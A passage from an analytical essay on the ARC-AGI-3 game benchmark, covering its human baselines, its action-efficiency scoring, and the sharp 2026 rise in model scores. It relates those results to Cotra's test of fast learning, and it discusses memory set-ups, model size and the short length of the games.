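ARC-AGI-3 is the closest public equivalent to Cotra's test. It is a set of 135 small turn-based games in which the best models now need fewer actions than a typical person. Players are told which actions are available, but not the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model can't rely on having read about them.

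The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who played in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that every game was finished by at least two people on their first and only try. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this result, but it doesn't describe a typical player. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

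ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the median among people who completed the level. If the model takes more actions than the median, its credit falls with the square of the ratio, so taking twice as many earns a quarter of the credit. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that reasoning between actions does not affect the score. The benchmark therefore measures sample efficiency but not compute efficiency. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best player instead of the median, but the new scoring rules raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

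Scores rose extraordinarily fast during 2026.

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

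ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the July score as a record, and it lasted about two months.

The two results for GPT-6 Astra came from the same model with different memory set-ups. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative preserves its hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it gets too long. This raised the best score by 37 percentage points and lowered the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the older GPT-5.6, which solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the standard set-up.

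Some of the improvement in 2026 therefore involved no additional training. A model that learns in its memory learns badly when part of that memory is repeatedly erased, so the early scores seem to have understated what the models could do. The erased memory can't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-6 Astra did twice as well as the July record even with notes alone.

ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra learned. The model turned each game into a compact set of rules, written in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan its moves. Leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people. In a separate test where the model could run its own code, it wrote a program to find its way through one maze-like game, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. This way of learning is very different from the small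 adjustments of gradient descent, and much closer to the reasoning from evidence that Cotra thought gradient descent lacked.

Smaller models have scored much lower. In ARC Prize's results for October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, Inkling 2 Small 2.55% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%, although all three scored at least 89% on the first ARC-AGI test, whose puzzles involve no exploration. This fits Cotra's suggestion that fast learning might appear only in large networks. But different set-ups may account for part of the gap, and size isn't the only way to achieve a high score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research group Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

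On these games, the leading models have passed Cotra's test with far less than a few hours of experience. The test allows earlier practice on other games, so the models would still pass if developers had trained them on the public games or imitations of them. Such training would matter for the argument about meta-learning, though, because it might have included rewards across several attempts, as in LaMer and ORBIT. We can't tell from the scores how much of the ability came from an explicit outer loop.

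The games are also short. People tried about nine in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes, whereas Cotra's 2020 estimate of the cost of a game-learning model assumed that judging its progress would take an hour of play. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 has finished Pokémon FireRed, which takes a person many hours, but players have been writing guides to that game since 2004. A convincing result on longer games would need a new game in which the model has to keep improving for hours after it has understood the rules.
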